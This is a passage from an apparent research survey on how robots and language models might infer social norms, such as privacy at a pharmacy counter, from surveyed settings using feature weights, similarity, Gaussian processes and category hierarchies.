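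The 2023 scores are also doubtful evidence of how well the model would do on unsurveyed settings. Ziems and colleagues put 80% of the data into training and 10% into the final test, with no combination of setting and behaviour in both. If "singing in a restaurant" was in the test, it was not in the training data, but singing on a bus could have been, and so could tipping, flirting and drinking alcohol in a restaurant. If the split was otherwise random, even a setting with only ten behaviours had about a one in ten million chance (0.2^10) of being left out of training entirely. Practically every setting in the test must therefore have been in the training data as well.

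RoBERTa's 75.4% thus shows that a model can fill gaps in settings it already has data on. For the pharmacy, the relevant experiment would hold out a clinic, a hospital and a dentist's office together. The data are available, so this would take some computing time but no new survey. *NormBank* does include transfer experiments, but these test whether training on its data helps with other tasks. On a set of moral dilemmas, for example, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.1%. This is good evidence that the collection contains useful social knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a model can work out the norms of a new setting.

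### When features don't add up

The additive formula has a more basic problem, and *NormBank* was built around that problem. In Ziems and colleagues' example, it is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. No pair of weights can produce this result, because if being a waiter and being at work each barely change the rating, their sum barely changes it too.

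Norms of this kind are defeasible, meaning they hold by default but a further fact, even an ordinary one, can cancel them. A small child may dance in a hospital waiting room, but people would be taken aback if an adult visiting a dying relative did so. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of a joke that is acceptable about one's own family but may be offensive about a friend's. The joke and the family can be the same in both cases, with only the speaker's relationship to the family changed, so a list of who is present and what they say would not capture the difference.

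Calling out at the pharmacy follows the soda pattern. Calling out a patient's medicine in front of strangers is not acceptable, though calling out a coffee order in front of them is fine, and so is calling out the medicine to a colleague when only staff can hear.

The obvious reply is to give the combination a weight of its own. For two features the formula becomes

rating(b, s) = a_b + w_b1·x_s1 + w_b2·x_s2 + u_b12·x_s1·x_s2

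The last term is zero unless both features are present. To learn u, the robot needs at least one surveyed setting with both, such as a clinic's waiting room. Suppose people there rate calling out a patient's name and treatment at 2. The weights alone predicted 6, so u is −4, and the prediction for the pharmacy drops from 6 to 2, which is probably about right. But the whole correction comes from one waiting room, so anything peculiar to that room also affects the prediction.

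Terms of this kind need a lot of data. Twenty features make 190 pairs, so the 37 behaviours in the American grid would require 7,030 extra weights, to be learned from 555 cells. Combinations of three features would add another 42,180. The roles, attributes and environmental conditions in SCENE form about 1.8 million pairs, more than ten times the number of norms in *NormBank*. A combined term such as u is also harder to measure than a simple weight, because it depends on four average ratings, while a weight is the difference between two. If each average has a standard error of 0.32 points, which is typical of the American grid, the standard error is about 0.45 for a weight and 0.64 for u.

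Most of these combinations presumably don't matter, but it is hard to find the few that do. RoBERTa had no list of combinations and had to learn the important ones from examples, which is an advantage of training a language model on text over fitting a formula. Another approach is to start with a general rule and add a condition only when an exception turns up. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built such a system for a Baxter robot, which had to learn what it was allowed to do with other people's belongings.

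The important feature there is whether an object is owned. A typical rule forbids throwing something away if anyone owns it. When a person permits an action that a rule forbids, the program searches for a further condition that separates the permitted object from the forbidden ones, such as its colour or location, and narrows the rule to match. The program also searches for a narrower version of a direct instruction if it conflicts with earlier examples, because someone who tells a robot not to touch their things may mean only while they are using them. Ownership can be uncertain. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to somebody, the rule applies with a strength of 0.75, and the robot leaves the wallet alone if that exceeds a threshold set by its user.

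This method needs roughly one correction per exception, and there are far fewer exceptions than possible combinations. The rule about throwing things away also isn't limited to one setting, so it could apply to a shopping bag that a customer has left on the pharmacy counter. But the robot learns of each exception only after someone speaks up. Tan and colleagues also assume that anything is allowed unless a rule forbids it. At the pharmacy, the robot would then read out the names of medicines until somebody objected, and an embarrassed customer might well say nothing.

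Features can also bring in norms that contradict each other. The robot should speak up for a customer who is hard of hearing, but keep its voice down if strangers are listening. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested language models on norms and conflicts between them in cleaning, tidying and serving. Their test contains 9,000 questions in nine categories. Each category keeps to one norm or conflict while the objects and settings change, from a kitchen to a living room or a garden, which is a sensible way to test whether a model can apply a norm to new surroundings. Even the best models were inconsistent, particularly where the norm was implicit or in conflict with another. However, the models included GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the result shows that the task was hard for small models but is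 little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Describing the objection instead

A feature model needs so many weights because it treats every behaviour as a separate case. Shouting, singing, whistling and laughing each get their own weight for "people are reading", although people object to all four for the same reason. Describing behaviours by what makes people object to them might require fewer weights.

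In their American study, Eriksson and colleagues had participants rate how loud, aggressive and pleasurable each of the 37 behaviours is, and how much space it takes up. Loudness, aggression and taking up space can bother bystanders, whereas pleasure benefits the person who acts. Aggressiveness correlated most strongly with a behaviour's overall appropriateness (−0.71), followed by pleasure (0.70), space (−0.47) and loudness (−0.36). The four properties together accounted for about 63% of the variation in overall appropriateness between behaviours. For example, laughing is nearly as loud as fighting, but it is pleasant and not aggressive, and its average appropriateness rating is 6.82, compared with 0.71 for fighting.

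This helps with behaviours that aren't on the list, because a few people can quickly judge how loud or aggressive a new one is. The estimate would be rough. The published coefficients put shouting about 2.5 points below talking, but the real gap is 4.2. The four properties also don't capture what a person says, so quietly telling a customer about the weather gets the same score as quietly telling them about an infection. Eriksson and colleagues list privacy among the things they left out.

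The 63% concerns averages over all 15 situations, so it doesn't help with a particular setting either. One could combine the two approaches by giving a weight to each pairing of a behaviour's property with a setting's feature. For example, "loud" paired with "people are reading" would get one negative weight, which would apply to shouting, singing and whistling. Four properties and five features need 4 × 5 = 20 weights, whereas giving each of the 37 behaviours its own weights would need 37 × 5 = 185. A test on held-out settings could show whether using fewer weights makes the predictions much less accurate.

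*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* records why people object to a behaviour. For 15 behaviours in each of ten situations, participants classed the main problem as vulgarity, inconsiderateness, lack of sense or "other", or answered that no one would disapprove. Each concern's score is the share of participants who chose it. Kissing in a job interview mostly struck people as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies as lacking sense.

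These scores are very closely correlated with the appropriateness ratings. Across the 15 behaviours, the average rating has a correlation of −0.85 with the combined score for vulgarity and inconsiderateness. The researchers then subtracted each behaviour's average from its ratings in the 150 combinations, leaving the setting effect plus the interaction. This remainder has a correlation of −0.95 with inconsiderateness and lack of sense, measured in the same way, so those two scores account for about 90% of the remaining variation.

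The result is less impressive as a prediction because "No one would disapprove" was one of the five answers. When many people choose it, the scores for all the concerns have to fall. A concern score therefore measures partly the kind of objection and partly how many people think there is one, and the second is nearly an appropriateness rating. Some of the −0.95 must come from this overlap. Asking only which problem would be the main one, without the option that there is none, could reduce it.

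The same caution applies to *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026), which builds a general theory on the type of concern. Its model accounts for 88% of the variation in 150 everyday norms across many societies. The model's inputs are how much concern a behaviour evokes, which type of concern it is, and how sensitive a society is to that type. A robot in an unsurveyed setting doesn't yet have the first two inputs.

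### Can a robot know the concern without a survey?

In both studies of concerns in particular settings, the scores came from people who had been asked about those settings. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked language models for the ratings, but they also took the vulgarity scores from the human survey. To use concerns for transfer, the robot needs to estimate them for a setting where no one has been surveyed.

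A model could copy a behaviour's vulgarity score from other settings, since vulgarity hardly depends on the situation, but it would have to work out inconsiderateness from features of the setting and the behaviour. For example, a loud behaviour will disturb people who are reading. The model would infer the concern from the features and then the norm from the concern, which can make its reasoning easier to check. A pharmacist could more easily correct the claim that customers mind being overheard than a weight of −4.

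Lack of sense is harder to judge, since it depends on what a place is for. A robot may be able to use how common a behaviour is instead. Across the same 150 combinations, behaviours that people consider common also tend to be appropriate (a correlation of 0.84). When the researchers took commonness into account, lack of sense explained almost none of the differences between societies any more. A robot with a camera could spend a week counting how often people do each thing. But the published figures are people's impressions of what is common, which may differ from a count. Common practice at a pharmacy counter can also fall short of what customers demand.

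None of this has been properly tested. With the existing data, a researcher could hold out one of the ten situations, have a program estimate the concerns from a description of the place, and check whether the resulting ratings are more accurate than the behaviour averages.

### Who learns what about whom

For privacy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a more specific scheme, called contextual integrity. It describes any flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or with consent. On her account, a flow respects privacy if it conforms to the norms of its context, so information isn't private or public in itself. A patient's diagnosis, for example, can properly go to a doctor but not to an employer.

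This describes the pharmacy problem better than "talking" or "calling out" does, and it shows both what is wrong and what the robot could change. When the robot announces a name and a medicine, it sends the same information to the customer and to everyone in the queue. The sender, subject and content are the same in both flows, and the one to the queue is objectionable only because of its recipients. If the robot leaves out the medicine, the type of information changes, and the queue hears about as much as American guidance lets a doctor's office call out in its waiting room. If the robot lowers its voice, fewer people receive the information.

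A researcher can survey such flows by filling in the blanks in a sentence. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues varied the device that sends the information, the type of data, the recipient and the terms under which it is sent. They asked 1,731 American adults how acceptable the 3,840 resulting flows were. Because they combined the elements systematically, they could compare flows that differ in a single element and see where a combination matters more than the individual elements.

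A similar survey about health information in public places would be manageable. Three senders, five recipients, six types of information and four sets of terms make 360 flows, fewer than the American grid has cells. If the survey's sentences didn't mention a place, the answers might apply wherever staff discuss somebody's health near strangers, even in places no one has surveyed.

Nissenbaum's own theory gives a reason to doubt this, because the norms for a flow belong to a context such as health care or commerce. A flow with the same five elements may be acceptable in one context but not in another. A pharmacy counter inside a supermarket belongs to both health care and commerce, and the five elements alone don't determine which norms apply there.

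## Can norms be borrowed from the most similar known settings?

Someone who had visited clinics and shops but never a pharmacy would probably get through a first visit without much trouble by treating it as a bit of both. A robot can do something similar with survey data by finding surveyed settings that resemble the pharmacy as a whole, rather than breaking it into features, and borrowing their ratings.

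### Weighting settings by similarity

The robot first needs a similarity measure, a rule that gives each pair of settings a number, say from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. It then compares the new setting with every known one and averages the known ratings, giving more weight to similar settings:

predicted rating = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_K·r_K

Here r_k is the behaviour's rating in known setting k. The weight w_k is that setting's similarity to the new one, divided by the sum of all similarities so that the weights add up to 1.

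The simplest version, nearest neighbour, gives the most similar setting all the weight and copies its ratings. At the other extreme, every known setting gets the same weight, and the prediction is the baseline, the behaviour's average. Most versions lie in between, depending on how steeply the weights fall as settings become less alike. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying principles of generalization*, describe the psychologist Shepard's classic finding that the chance of people carrying a response over from one thing to another falls exponentially with the distance between the two. The weights could follow the same rule, so that if one step of distance halves the weight, a second step halves it again.

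### Reading in church

In the American grid, reading has a rating of 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. If the church rating were hidden, the robot would have to predict it from the other two. A church seems far more like a class than a sidewalk, since people in both sit in rows, face a speaker and mostly keep quiet.

| Method | Weight of class | Weight of sidewalk | Prediction | Error |
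|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0 | 7.89 | 1.46 |
| Invented similarity weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.20 | 0.77 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.17 | 0.26 |

The robot's prediction gets worse the more it relies on similarity. With equal weights, which ignore similarity, the prediction is off by less than the typical standard error of a cell (0.32), so it is effectively exact.

This one cell does show that two settings can be alike in many ways and still differ on a particular behaviour. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people pictured worshippers reading hymns or scripture together, which is different from reading a textbook in class.

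But the example can't show that equal weights are the better method. The church's rating lies between the other two, so some pair of weights had to give it exactly (about 0.58 and 0.42), and equal weights are close to that pair. If the sidewalk were the hidden setting, no weighted average of the other two ratings, 7.89 and 6.43, could be as low as its true rating of 4.45. All three cells also come from the list that one language model misjudged most, so they aren't typical. Only a test on whole held-out settings could tell which weights work better.

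### When no known setting is close

A weighted average always produces a number, even when the nearest known setting is nothing like the new one. Gaussian-process regression also reports how uncertain the number is. It treats a behaviour's ratings across settings as draws from one joint bell-shaped distribution, in which similar settings tend to have similar ratings. A covariance function specifies how strongly. The textbook chapter *Regression* uses this one as its main example:

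k(x, x′) = exp(−½·|x − x′|² / ℓ²)

The distance between two settings is |x − x′|. The length-scale ℓ is roughly how far one has to move before the rating can change much. The value of k is close to 1 for settings that are nearly identical and approaches 0 for distant ones. The prediction and its uncertainty are then

prediction = m + kᵀK⁻¹(r − m)

variance = σ²·(1 − kᵀK⁻¹k)

where m is the behaviour's average, r the list of known ratings, k the list of the new setting's correlations with the known settings, K the table of the known settings' correlations with each other, and σ² the variance of the ratings before the robot knows anything about the setting. (These versions leave out survey noise.)

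For reading in church, take 6.17 as the average and suppose that ratings in church have a correlation of 0.8 with those in class and 0.2 with those on the sidewalk, while class and sidewalk ratings are uncorrelated. The prediction is 6.17 + 0.8 × 1.72 − 0.2 × 1.72 = 7.20, the same as before. The share of variance left is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. If σ is 1.6 points, the standard deviation falls to 0.9, and the range within two standard deviations of the prediction is 5.4 to 9.0, which includes the true rating of 6.43.

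If the new setting is instead a football game, with a correlation of 0.1 with the sidewalk and none with the class, the prediction is 6.00, almost exactly the behaviour's average, and the standard deviation stays at 1.59. The robot is using little more than the average, and the unchanged standard deviation shows that the known settings add almost no information. Roboticists already use uncertainty this way for physical tasks. *A context-adaptive policy framework for robust and reactive robotic manipulation* (2024) uses uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data to identify situations unlike any the robot has trained on.

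The term K⁻¹ deals with a second problem, duplicated evidence. If a survey covers a clinic, a dentist's surgery and a supermarket, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the pharmacy, a plain weighted average gives health care two thirds of the weight just because two of the three places provide it. Suppose the clinic and the dentist have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and neither is correlated with the supermarket. Gaussian-process regression then gives them weights of about 0.32 each and the supermarket 0.60, so health care and shopping count about equally.

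However, the variance formula uses only correlations based on similarity, not the ratings themselves. If the similarity measure wrongly rates the pharmacy as very similar to shops, the robot will get a wrong prediction with a misleadingly narrow interval.

### Do similar-looking places have similar norms?

The choice of similarity measure therefore matters more than the choice of formula. Wu and colleagues recall an old complaint that similarity is too flexible to explain anything, because it can be defined in endless ways for any two things. The pharmacy counter, for example, has shelves, price labels and a queue, so a robot that judged similarity by appearance would treat it as a shop and name the medicine out loud.

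In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had a Pepper robot recognise places by their appearance and learn what it could do there. The researchers drove it through ten locations on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper filmed each room while turning its head, and a neural network trained on pictures of places converted the images into lists of numbers. The program grouped similar images of each kind of room into clusters and stored the centre of each cluster. At the next location, it used the distance from the new images to the nearest stored centre to classify the place as familiar or new. If the place was new, the robot asked a person what it was called.

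Pepper was right about four of the five locations in a new category and four of the five in a known one. It then asked three random yes-or-no questions, each about whether one of its six actions was permissible there. The actions were talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. If the first answer about a norm was yes, the norm got an interval of [1, 1], and if it was no, the norm got [0, 0].

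In a scene it didn't know, Pepper started with no norms. It had just calculated the distances needed for a weighted average, but it borrowed nothing from the rooms it had already learned. Ayub and Wagner did not have the robot use the norms to choose actions, which they left for future work. Their experiment shows that a robot can notice that it is somewhere new, which careful transfer requires, but it does not test transfer.

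The published table of intervals also shows that they rest on little evidence. At three questions per location, Pepper asked at most 30. It recorded norms for 24 combinations of action and room type. Six of these have mixed intervals, which need at least two answers each, and the other 18 need at least one, which accounts for all 30 questions. Every interval of [0, 0] or [1, 1] therefore came from one answer, and each time Pepper asked the same question in two rooms of the same type, it got a different reply. For instance, Pepper was told that talking quietly was not permissible in the first library but was permissible in the second, which moved the interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. An experimenter typed the answers based on earlier norm studies, so the disagreement isn't evidence about real libraries, but it does show that a zero-width interval after one answer is far too confident.

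Visual similarity is an unreliable guide to whether settings share norms. Ayub and Wagner describe two of their bathrooms as drastically different from each other, though bathrooms presumably share most of their norms. The crowded living room and crowded office of Karpinski and colleagues look alike but have different norms. Even after training in every room, their model's scores correlated at only 0.55 with people's ratings. Each picture had about three raters, so noise in the ratings must partly explain the low correlation.

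### Matching places by words

Word association seems to do better for the pharmacy, because people who hear "pharmacy" probably think of medicine, prescriptions and illness, which would put it near the clinic. But Malle and colleagues found that associations are a poor guide to norms. In a follow-up to their listing study, they asked people what comes to mind in each scene, as well as what one should do there. For the restaurant, only one of the top ten answers about what one should do shared its content with any of the top ten associations.

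A robot therefore can't infer a place's norms from the words people associate with it. The result is weaker evidence against using those words to match places. Two restaurants could share the same associations and the same norms even if the associations had nothing in common with the norms, and Malle and colleagues did not compare settings in this way. They also report the figure for only one scene.

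*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of matching by text. It contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short first-person videos. For each video, the model chooses the most appropriate next action from five options, chooses the reason for it, and marks every acceptable action. To help the model, the researchers had another model describe each scene in words and turned the description into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They stored half of the questions with their correct actions. For each new video, the program found the five stored scenes with the most similar embeddings and added their correct actions to the prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The scores below are percentages.

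| | Action and reason both right | Action right | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 39.8 | 44.9 | 59.6 |
| With five random scenes | 41.3 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| With the five most similar scenes | 49.2 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| People | 92.4 | 92.4 | 85.1 |

GPT-4o is long out of date, so the differences between the rows matter more than the scores. Similar scenes helped more than random ones in every column, by between 3.5 and 7.9 points, which is good evidence that this kind of similarity contains some information about norms. For choosing the action, though, most of the improvement came from having any examples at all. A robot also needs to recognise which actions are acceptable, and the model became worse at this (last column), perhaps because each stored scene came with only one correct action.

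It is also unclear how far the benefit extends to new kinds of settings. Rezaei and colleagues sorted the videos by type of activity and stored half of the questions from each category, so the test included no new categories. They did try 11 videos from robots, and the number of fully correct answers rose from one to five. That is encouraging, but 11 videos are very few, and the score for acceptable actions stayed at three out of 11. The program retrieves the five closest scenes however distant they are, and Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous protection against poor matches. A robot at the pharmacy could get five scenes from supermarket checkouts with no warning that they were a poor match.

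### What people do there

A third option is to compare what people do in each place. Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, studied which kind of similarity people use when they compare scenes. Twenty participants arranged pictures of 30 kinds of scene on a screen, placing similar ones close together, without being told what counted as similar. The researchers compared these arrangements with similarity measured in three ways: by the actions other people said one could carry out in the scene, by visual features from a neural network, and by the objects present. They had chosen scenes whose similarity to one another differed depending on the measure.

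Together the measures explained about half of the variation in the arrangements. Function alone accounted for 37.6% of that explained variation, visual features alone for 29.0% and objects alone for 1.4%, with the rest shared between measures. Function had a larger lead in an earlier study with 311 scene categories, which Groen and colleagues cite (45.2%, against 7.1% for visual features and 0.3% for objects). *Category systems for real-world scenes* adds that function may matter mainly for narrow categories, while simple image statistics may be enough for broad ones. A robot needs narrow categories to tell a pharmacy from a shop.

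These studies concern which scenes seem alike, not which have the same norms. Scenes that seem alike plausibly share norms, because many norms protect what people came to do, such as read in a library. But function doesn't settle which setting a pharmacy most resembles either, because people queue and pay there, as in a shop, and discuss their symptoms, as in a clinic. It therefore seems sensible for the robot to borrow the norms for queueing from the shop and the norms for talking about illness from the clinic.

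The robot needs a similarity score that depends on the behaviour as well as the pair of settings, so that the clinic counts for more when the behaviour reveals something about a person's health. This makes the method resemble the feature model, and the two are closely related mathematically. Kalish and co-authors show that learning explicit rules and using similarity can be two ways of describing the same solution, since a linear model with uncertain weights is also a Gaussian process. Choosing a similarity measure means choosing which features count and how much. In practice, the similarity version can handle far more features than there are surveyed settings, because it works with correlations between settings. But it still can't discover from 15 settings which of those features matter.

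### Learning which settings share norms

The right measure would be similarity in the norms themselves, but the robot can't calculate that for a setting no survey has covered. If a clinic and a pharmacy get the same ratings for every behaviour, the robot can use the clinic's ratings for the pharmacy, however different the two look. But it would need the pharmacy's ratings to know that they match, and then it wouldn't need to borrow the clinic's. Shepard's distances have the same problem. According to Wu and colleagues, he derived them from people's responses, placing things close together if people responded to them similarly, and nobody has responded to the unsurveyed setting yet.

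One option is to learn from surveyed settings which kinds of similarity usually go with similar norms. The 15 situations in the American grid form 105 pairs. A researcher can calculate how similar the ratings are within each pair, then find the combination of similarities in function, looks and wording that best predicts the result. The robot can measure all three at the pharmacy without a survey. Holding out one situation as a test would leave 91 pairs to learn from, but these come from only 14 situations, and one unusual situation would affect 13 of the pairs.

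*StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique from recommender systems, which suggest films based on other viewers' ratings. The program gives each rater, scene and robot action a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until they reproduce the known appropriateness ratings. Scenes that people rate alike tend to get similar lists, so the program learns directly from the ratings which scenes have similar norms. A scene without ratings has no such list, so *StARS* adds a second list, which a neural network computes from a description of the scene, such as its layout and the distances between people and objects. This second list would be available for a place nobody has rated.

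The approach improved predictions on two robotics datasets, one of living-room scenes and one of robot navigation. However, it is meant to predict how individual raters differ about the same scene. A researcher could adapt it to transfer norms between settings by replacing scenes with settings and raters with behaviours, and holding out whole settings.

The other option is to ask a few people in the new place. In the invented grid from earlier, eating and reading score 2 and 7 in the library, 4 and 8 in the clinic, and 9 and 6 in the kitchen. People at the pharmacy rate eating at 3 and reading at 7, and the robot has to predict the rating for talking. The library's ratings are closest, with an average difference of half a point, so nearest neighbour copies the library's 3 for talking, but the true rating is 5.

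The clinic is a better match once the robot allows for strictness. Both of the pharmacy's ratings are exactly 1 point below the clinic's, so the two places have the same pattern at different levels. Subtracting 1 from the clinic's rating of 6 for talking predicts 5 for the pharmacy, which is correct. A match on only two answers could easily be a coincidence, but the robot should still compare which behaviours people rate higher or lower than others, and correct for overall strictness separately.

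The robot's choice of questions also matters. Asking about eating is informative because its ratings range from 2 to 9 across the known settings, whereas ratings for reading vary by only 2 points. Pepper chose its questions at random. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) compared random questions with a method that picks the most informative ones, in a study of how people wanted a robot to move. With chosen questions, the model correctly predicted 74% of people's later preferences, against 62% with random ones. Preferences about motion aren't norms, but choosing questions should help at the pharmacy too, because a question on which the clinic and the shop already agree can't help the robot decide which of them to borrow from.

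## Can a hierarchy of settings show how far a norm reaches?

Suppose surveys find that people must keep their voices down in libraries, reading rooms and archives. A robot could store this as three separate norms, or as a single norm attached to a category that includes all three, such as "places for quiet study". With the second approach, when the robot enters a map room, which nobody has surveyed, it can apply the norm as soon as it classifies the room as a place for quiet study. It doesn't have to compare the map room with every setting on its list, as it would if it weighted settings by similarity.

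A hierarchy shows how far a norm reaches if it arranges settings by kind, but not if it arranges them by part. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, call the first a taxonomy and the second a partonomy. Whatever holds for all cars holds for sedans, which are a kind of car, but not necessarily for engines, which are part of a car. The pharmacy counter is part of a supermarket but a kind of pharmacy, so the robot should look for the counter's norms under pharmacies, and then under the broader kinds that pharmacies belong to. Some rules do pass from a whole to its parts, such as a building-wide smoking ban, but these are mostly house rules that the robot can get from the owner.

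### Hierarchies built for other purposes

The robot needs a hierarchy before it can inherit anything. Several exist, but their makers wanted to explain or predict something other than norms.

Psychologists have studied how people sort things into broader and narrower categories. People list very few attributes when asked about furniture. They list far more for tables, but only a few more for card tables than for tables. Psychologists call the middle level, where the list grows most, the basic level. Tversky and Hemenway found in 1983 that categories of scenes have a basic level too. They were studying categorisation, but their method was close to a norm survey. As Malle and colleagues point out, participants listed activities that were "appropriate" in each scene, so the answers probably reveal something about norms as well. However, two places that people think of as the same kind can differ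 in how strict they are.

According to *People, places, things and communities*, the American psychologist Roger Barker first developed his theory to make sense of observations of 16 children in a small Kansas town in the early 1950s. The same child's behaviour varied more between places than different children's behaviour did within one place. Barker could best predict what a child was doing from where she was, such as at a music lesson or a church service, according to *Can the Identity of a Behavior Setting Be Perceived*. He called settings like these behaviour settings, and gave each one boundaries in space and time. Researchers still use them to sort situations, for example in research on speech aids (*Behaviour settings as a way to order types of situations*).

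In Barker's approach, observers record what people actually do, which norm surveys don't measure. A hierarchy that grouped his settings by behaviour would put together places where behaviours are similarly prevalent, but it would be less informative about whether people demand those behaviours. Children may all sit still in church because adults insist on it or because nothing there prompts them to run about, and the observer would record the same behaviour in both cases.

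Computer scientists have made much longer lists. *Basic level scene understanding* describes a database of 908 scene categories, about seven times as many settings as NormBank's SCENE scheme has. The researchers went through WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, and picked out every concrete noun for a place that could complete a phrase such as "I am in a ...". But they wanted the categories for teaching computers to classify photographs, and categories that work for that may not work for norms. *Category systems for real-world scenes* notes that researchers designed one well-known model based on simple image statistics to separate just eight basic-level categories. Branches that broad might separate a coast from a street but still group a shop with a clinic.

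A hierarchy based on what people can do in a place seems more promising. *Visual scenes are categorized by function* (2016) used judgements from 5 million trials to measure how far apart people consider different scene categories, and a researcher could turn such distances into a tree. Where ratings exist, it is easy to check whether settings in the same branch share norms. For each behaviour, the researcher compares how much ratings vary within a branch and across the whole grid, then repeats the comparison with random branches. If ratings vary at least as much within the hierarchy's branches as within the random ones, the hierarchy is useless for transfer. The four clusters of situations that earlier research derived from appropriateness ratings would need new ratings for this test, because they would automatically pass on the ratings used to create them.

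### Defaults and exceptions

The simplest way to inherit is to let a rule pass down the hierarchy until a more specific rule overrides it. To find the norm for talking, the robot starts with the setting it is in and uses any rule attached there. If there is none, it moves up a level and looks again. An invented hierarchy might contain three rules:

- In indoor public places, people may talk at normal volume.
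- In places for quiet study, people must keep their voices down.
- At a library's story hour for children, people may talk at normal volume.

A robot at the story hour uses the last rule and never reaches the ban. In the map room it finds no rule, so it moves up the hierarchy to the rule for places for quiet study and lowers its voice. Each inherited norm is defeasible, meaning that a rule lower in the hierarchy can cancel it. This can greatly reduce what the robot has to store. If a norm holds in 95 of 100 settings, the robot stores one default and five exceptions instead of 100 separate rules.

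Deciding how high in the hierarchy to attach a rule is difficult. A rule attached too low never reaches a new setting, while one attached too high is applied where it doesn't hold, so that the robot whispers in railway stations, for example. The right height probably differs between prohibitions and prescriptions. In Malle and colleagues' lists, about half of the prohibitions recurred in other scenes but only one in eight prescriptions did, which suggests attaching prohibitions higher. Agreement among a few settings is also weak evidence about a whole branch. Even if libraries, reading rooms and archives were a random sample of places for quiet study and all three shared a norm, that norm could still fail in up to 63% of such places, at the 95% confidence level.

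Default rules have a more serious problem when a setting has two parents. A pharmacy is a shop, where a cashier may name the goods out loud. It is also a health service, where staff must not let strangers hear what a patient is taking. Neither parent is more specific than the other, so the robot can't tell which rule overrides the other. The textbook example in logic is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically aren't, the two rules don't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist. A program can be designed either to draw no conclusion in such cases or to pick one of the two arbitrarily.

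An engineer could add a rule that prohibitions beat permissions. It works in this case because nobody has to use a permission, so a robot that keeps quiet about the medicine breaks neither norm. But suppose that shops also require staff to check with the customer that the item is right before taking payment. The robot can't both check the item and say nothing about it, so it has to find another way to act, such as showing the customer the label. The engineer could instead write a separate rule for pharmacies that overrides both parents, but she would first have to find out what people expect in pharmacies, and the robot was supposed to work without that knowledge.

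Such conflicts are likely to be common. Tversky and Hemenway observe that basic-level categories seem to exclude each other, while higher and lower ones overlap. Nothing is both a cantaloupe and a ball, but a knife is a typical tool, weapon and kitchen utensil. At the lower level, a kitchen chair can also be a wooden chair and an armless chair. These examples are objects, but the same seems true of settings. People would readily call the counter a pharmacy, and it is an ordinary example of both a shop and a health service. A restaurant can be French, formal and outdoors, with norms attached to each.

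### Pooling the settings under a parent

Default rules treat a norm as holding or not holding. With appropriateness ratings, the robot can use a statistical model in which the settings under a parent vary around a common average. It combines that average with whatever answers it has from the new place:

estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here m is the parent's average rating for the behaviour, and τ is the standard deviation, or spread, between settings under that parent. In the new setting, n raters give an average rating of y, and σ is the spread between individual raters. The weight w determines how far the estimate moves from m towards y.

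Suppose taking a phone call has an average rating of 3 in health services, with a spread of 1.5 between settings and 2 between raters. Before the robot asks anyone at the pharmacy, its best guess is 3. It then asks four people, whose ratings average 5. Since σ²/n = 4/4 = 1, the weight is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69, and the estimate is 0.69 × 5 + 0.31 × 3, or about 4.4. The four ratings get more weight than the parent's average, but not all of the weight, because four people who happen to be tolerant could easily give an average that is a point too high. With 16 raters and the same average, the estimate would rise to 4.8.

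A spread of 2 between raters is realistic, because with 40 raters per cell it gives a standard error of 0.32, the median in the American grid. The spread between settings depends on the parent and the behaviour, and it strongly affects the result. The ranges below cover two standard deviations either side of the estimate.

| Spread between settings | Range before asking | Weight of the four raters | Estimate after asking | Range after asking |
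|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 to 4 | 0.20 | 3.4 | 2.5 to 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 6 | 0.69 | 4.4 | 2.7 to 6.0 |
| 3 | the whole scale | 0.90 | 4.8 | 2.9 to 6.7 |

If the robot treats anything above 4.5 as permitted, it can act on the tight parent in the top row without asking anyone, because the whole range lies below 4.5. It can't use the loose parent in the bottom row until somebody answers its question. The spread under a parent therefore measures how far the robot can trust an inherited norm, which a default rule doesn't provide. In the American grid, interactions alone seem to produce a spread of 1.3 to 1.9 points across all kinds of settings, so a branch with a spread of 1.5 is only a modest improvement on having no branches.

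The spread also partly answers the objection that restaurants of different kinds have different norms. These differences surely exist, though Malle and colleagues didn't measure them. "Restaurant" is still a useful category because some norms hold across it. Restaurants everywhere expect customers to pay, so the spread for leaving without paying should be tiny, whereas eating with one's fingers may be normal in one restaurant and rude in another. The robot can therefore inherit the norm about paying and ask whether eating with fingers is acceptable.

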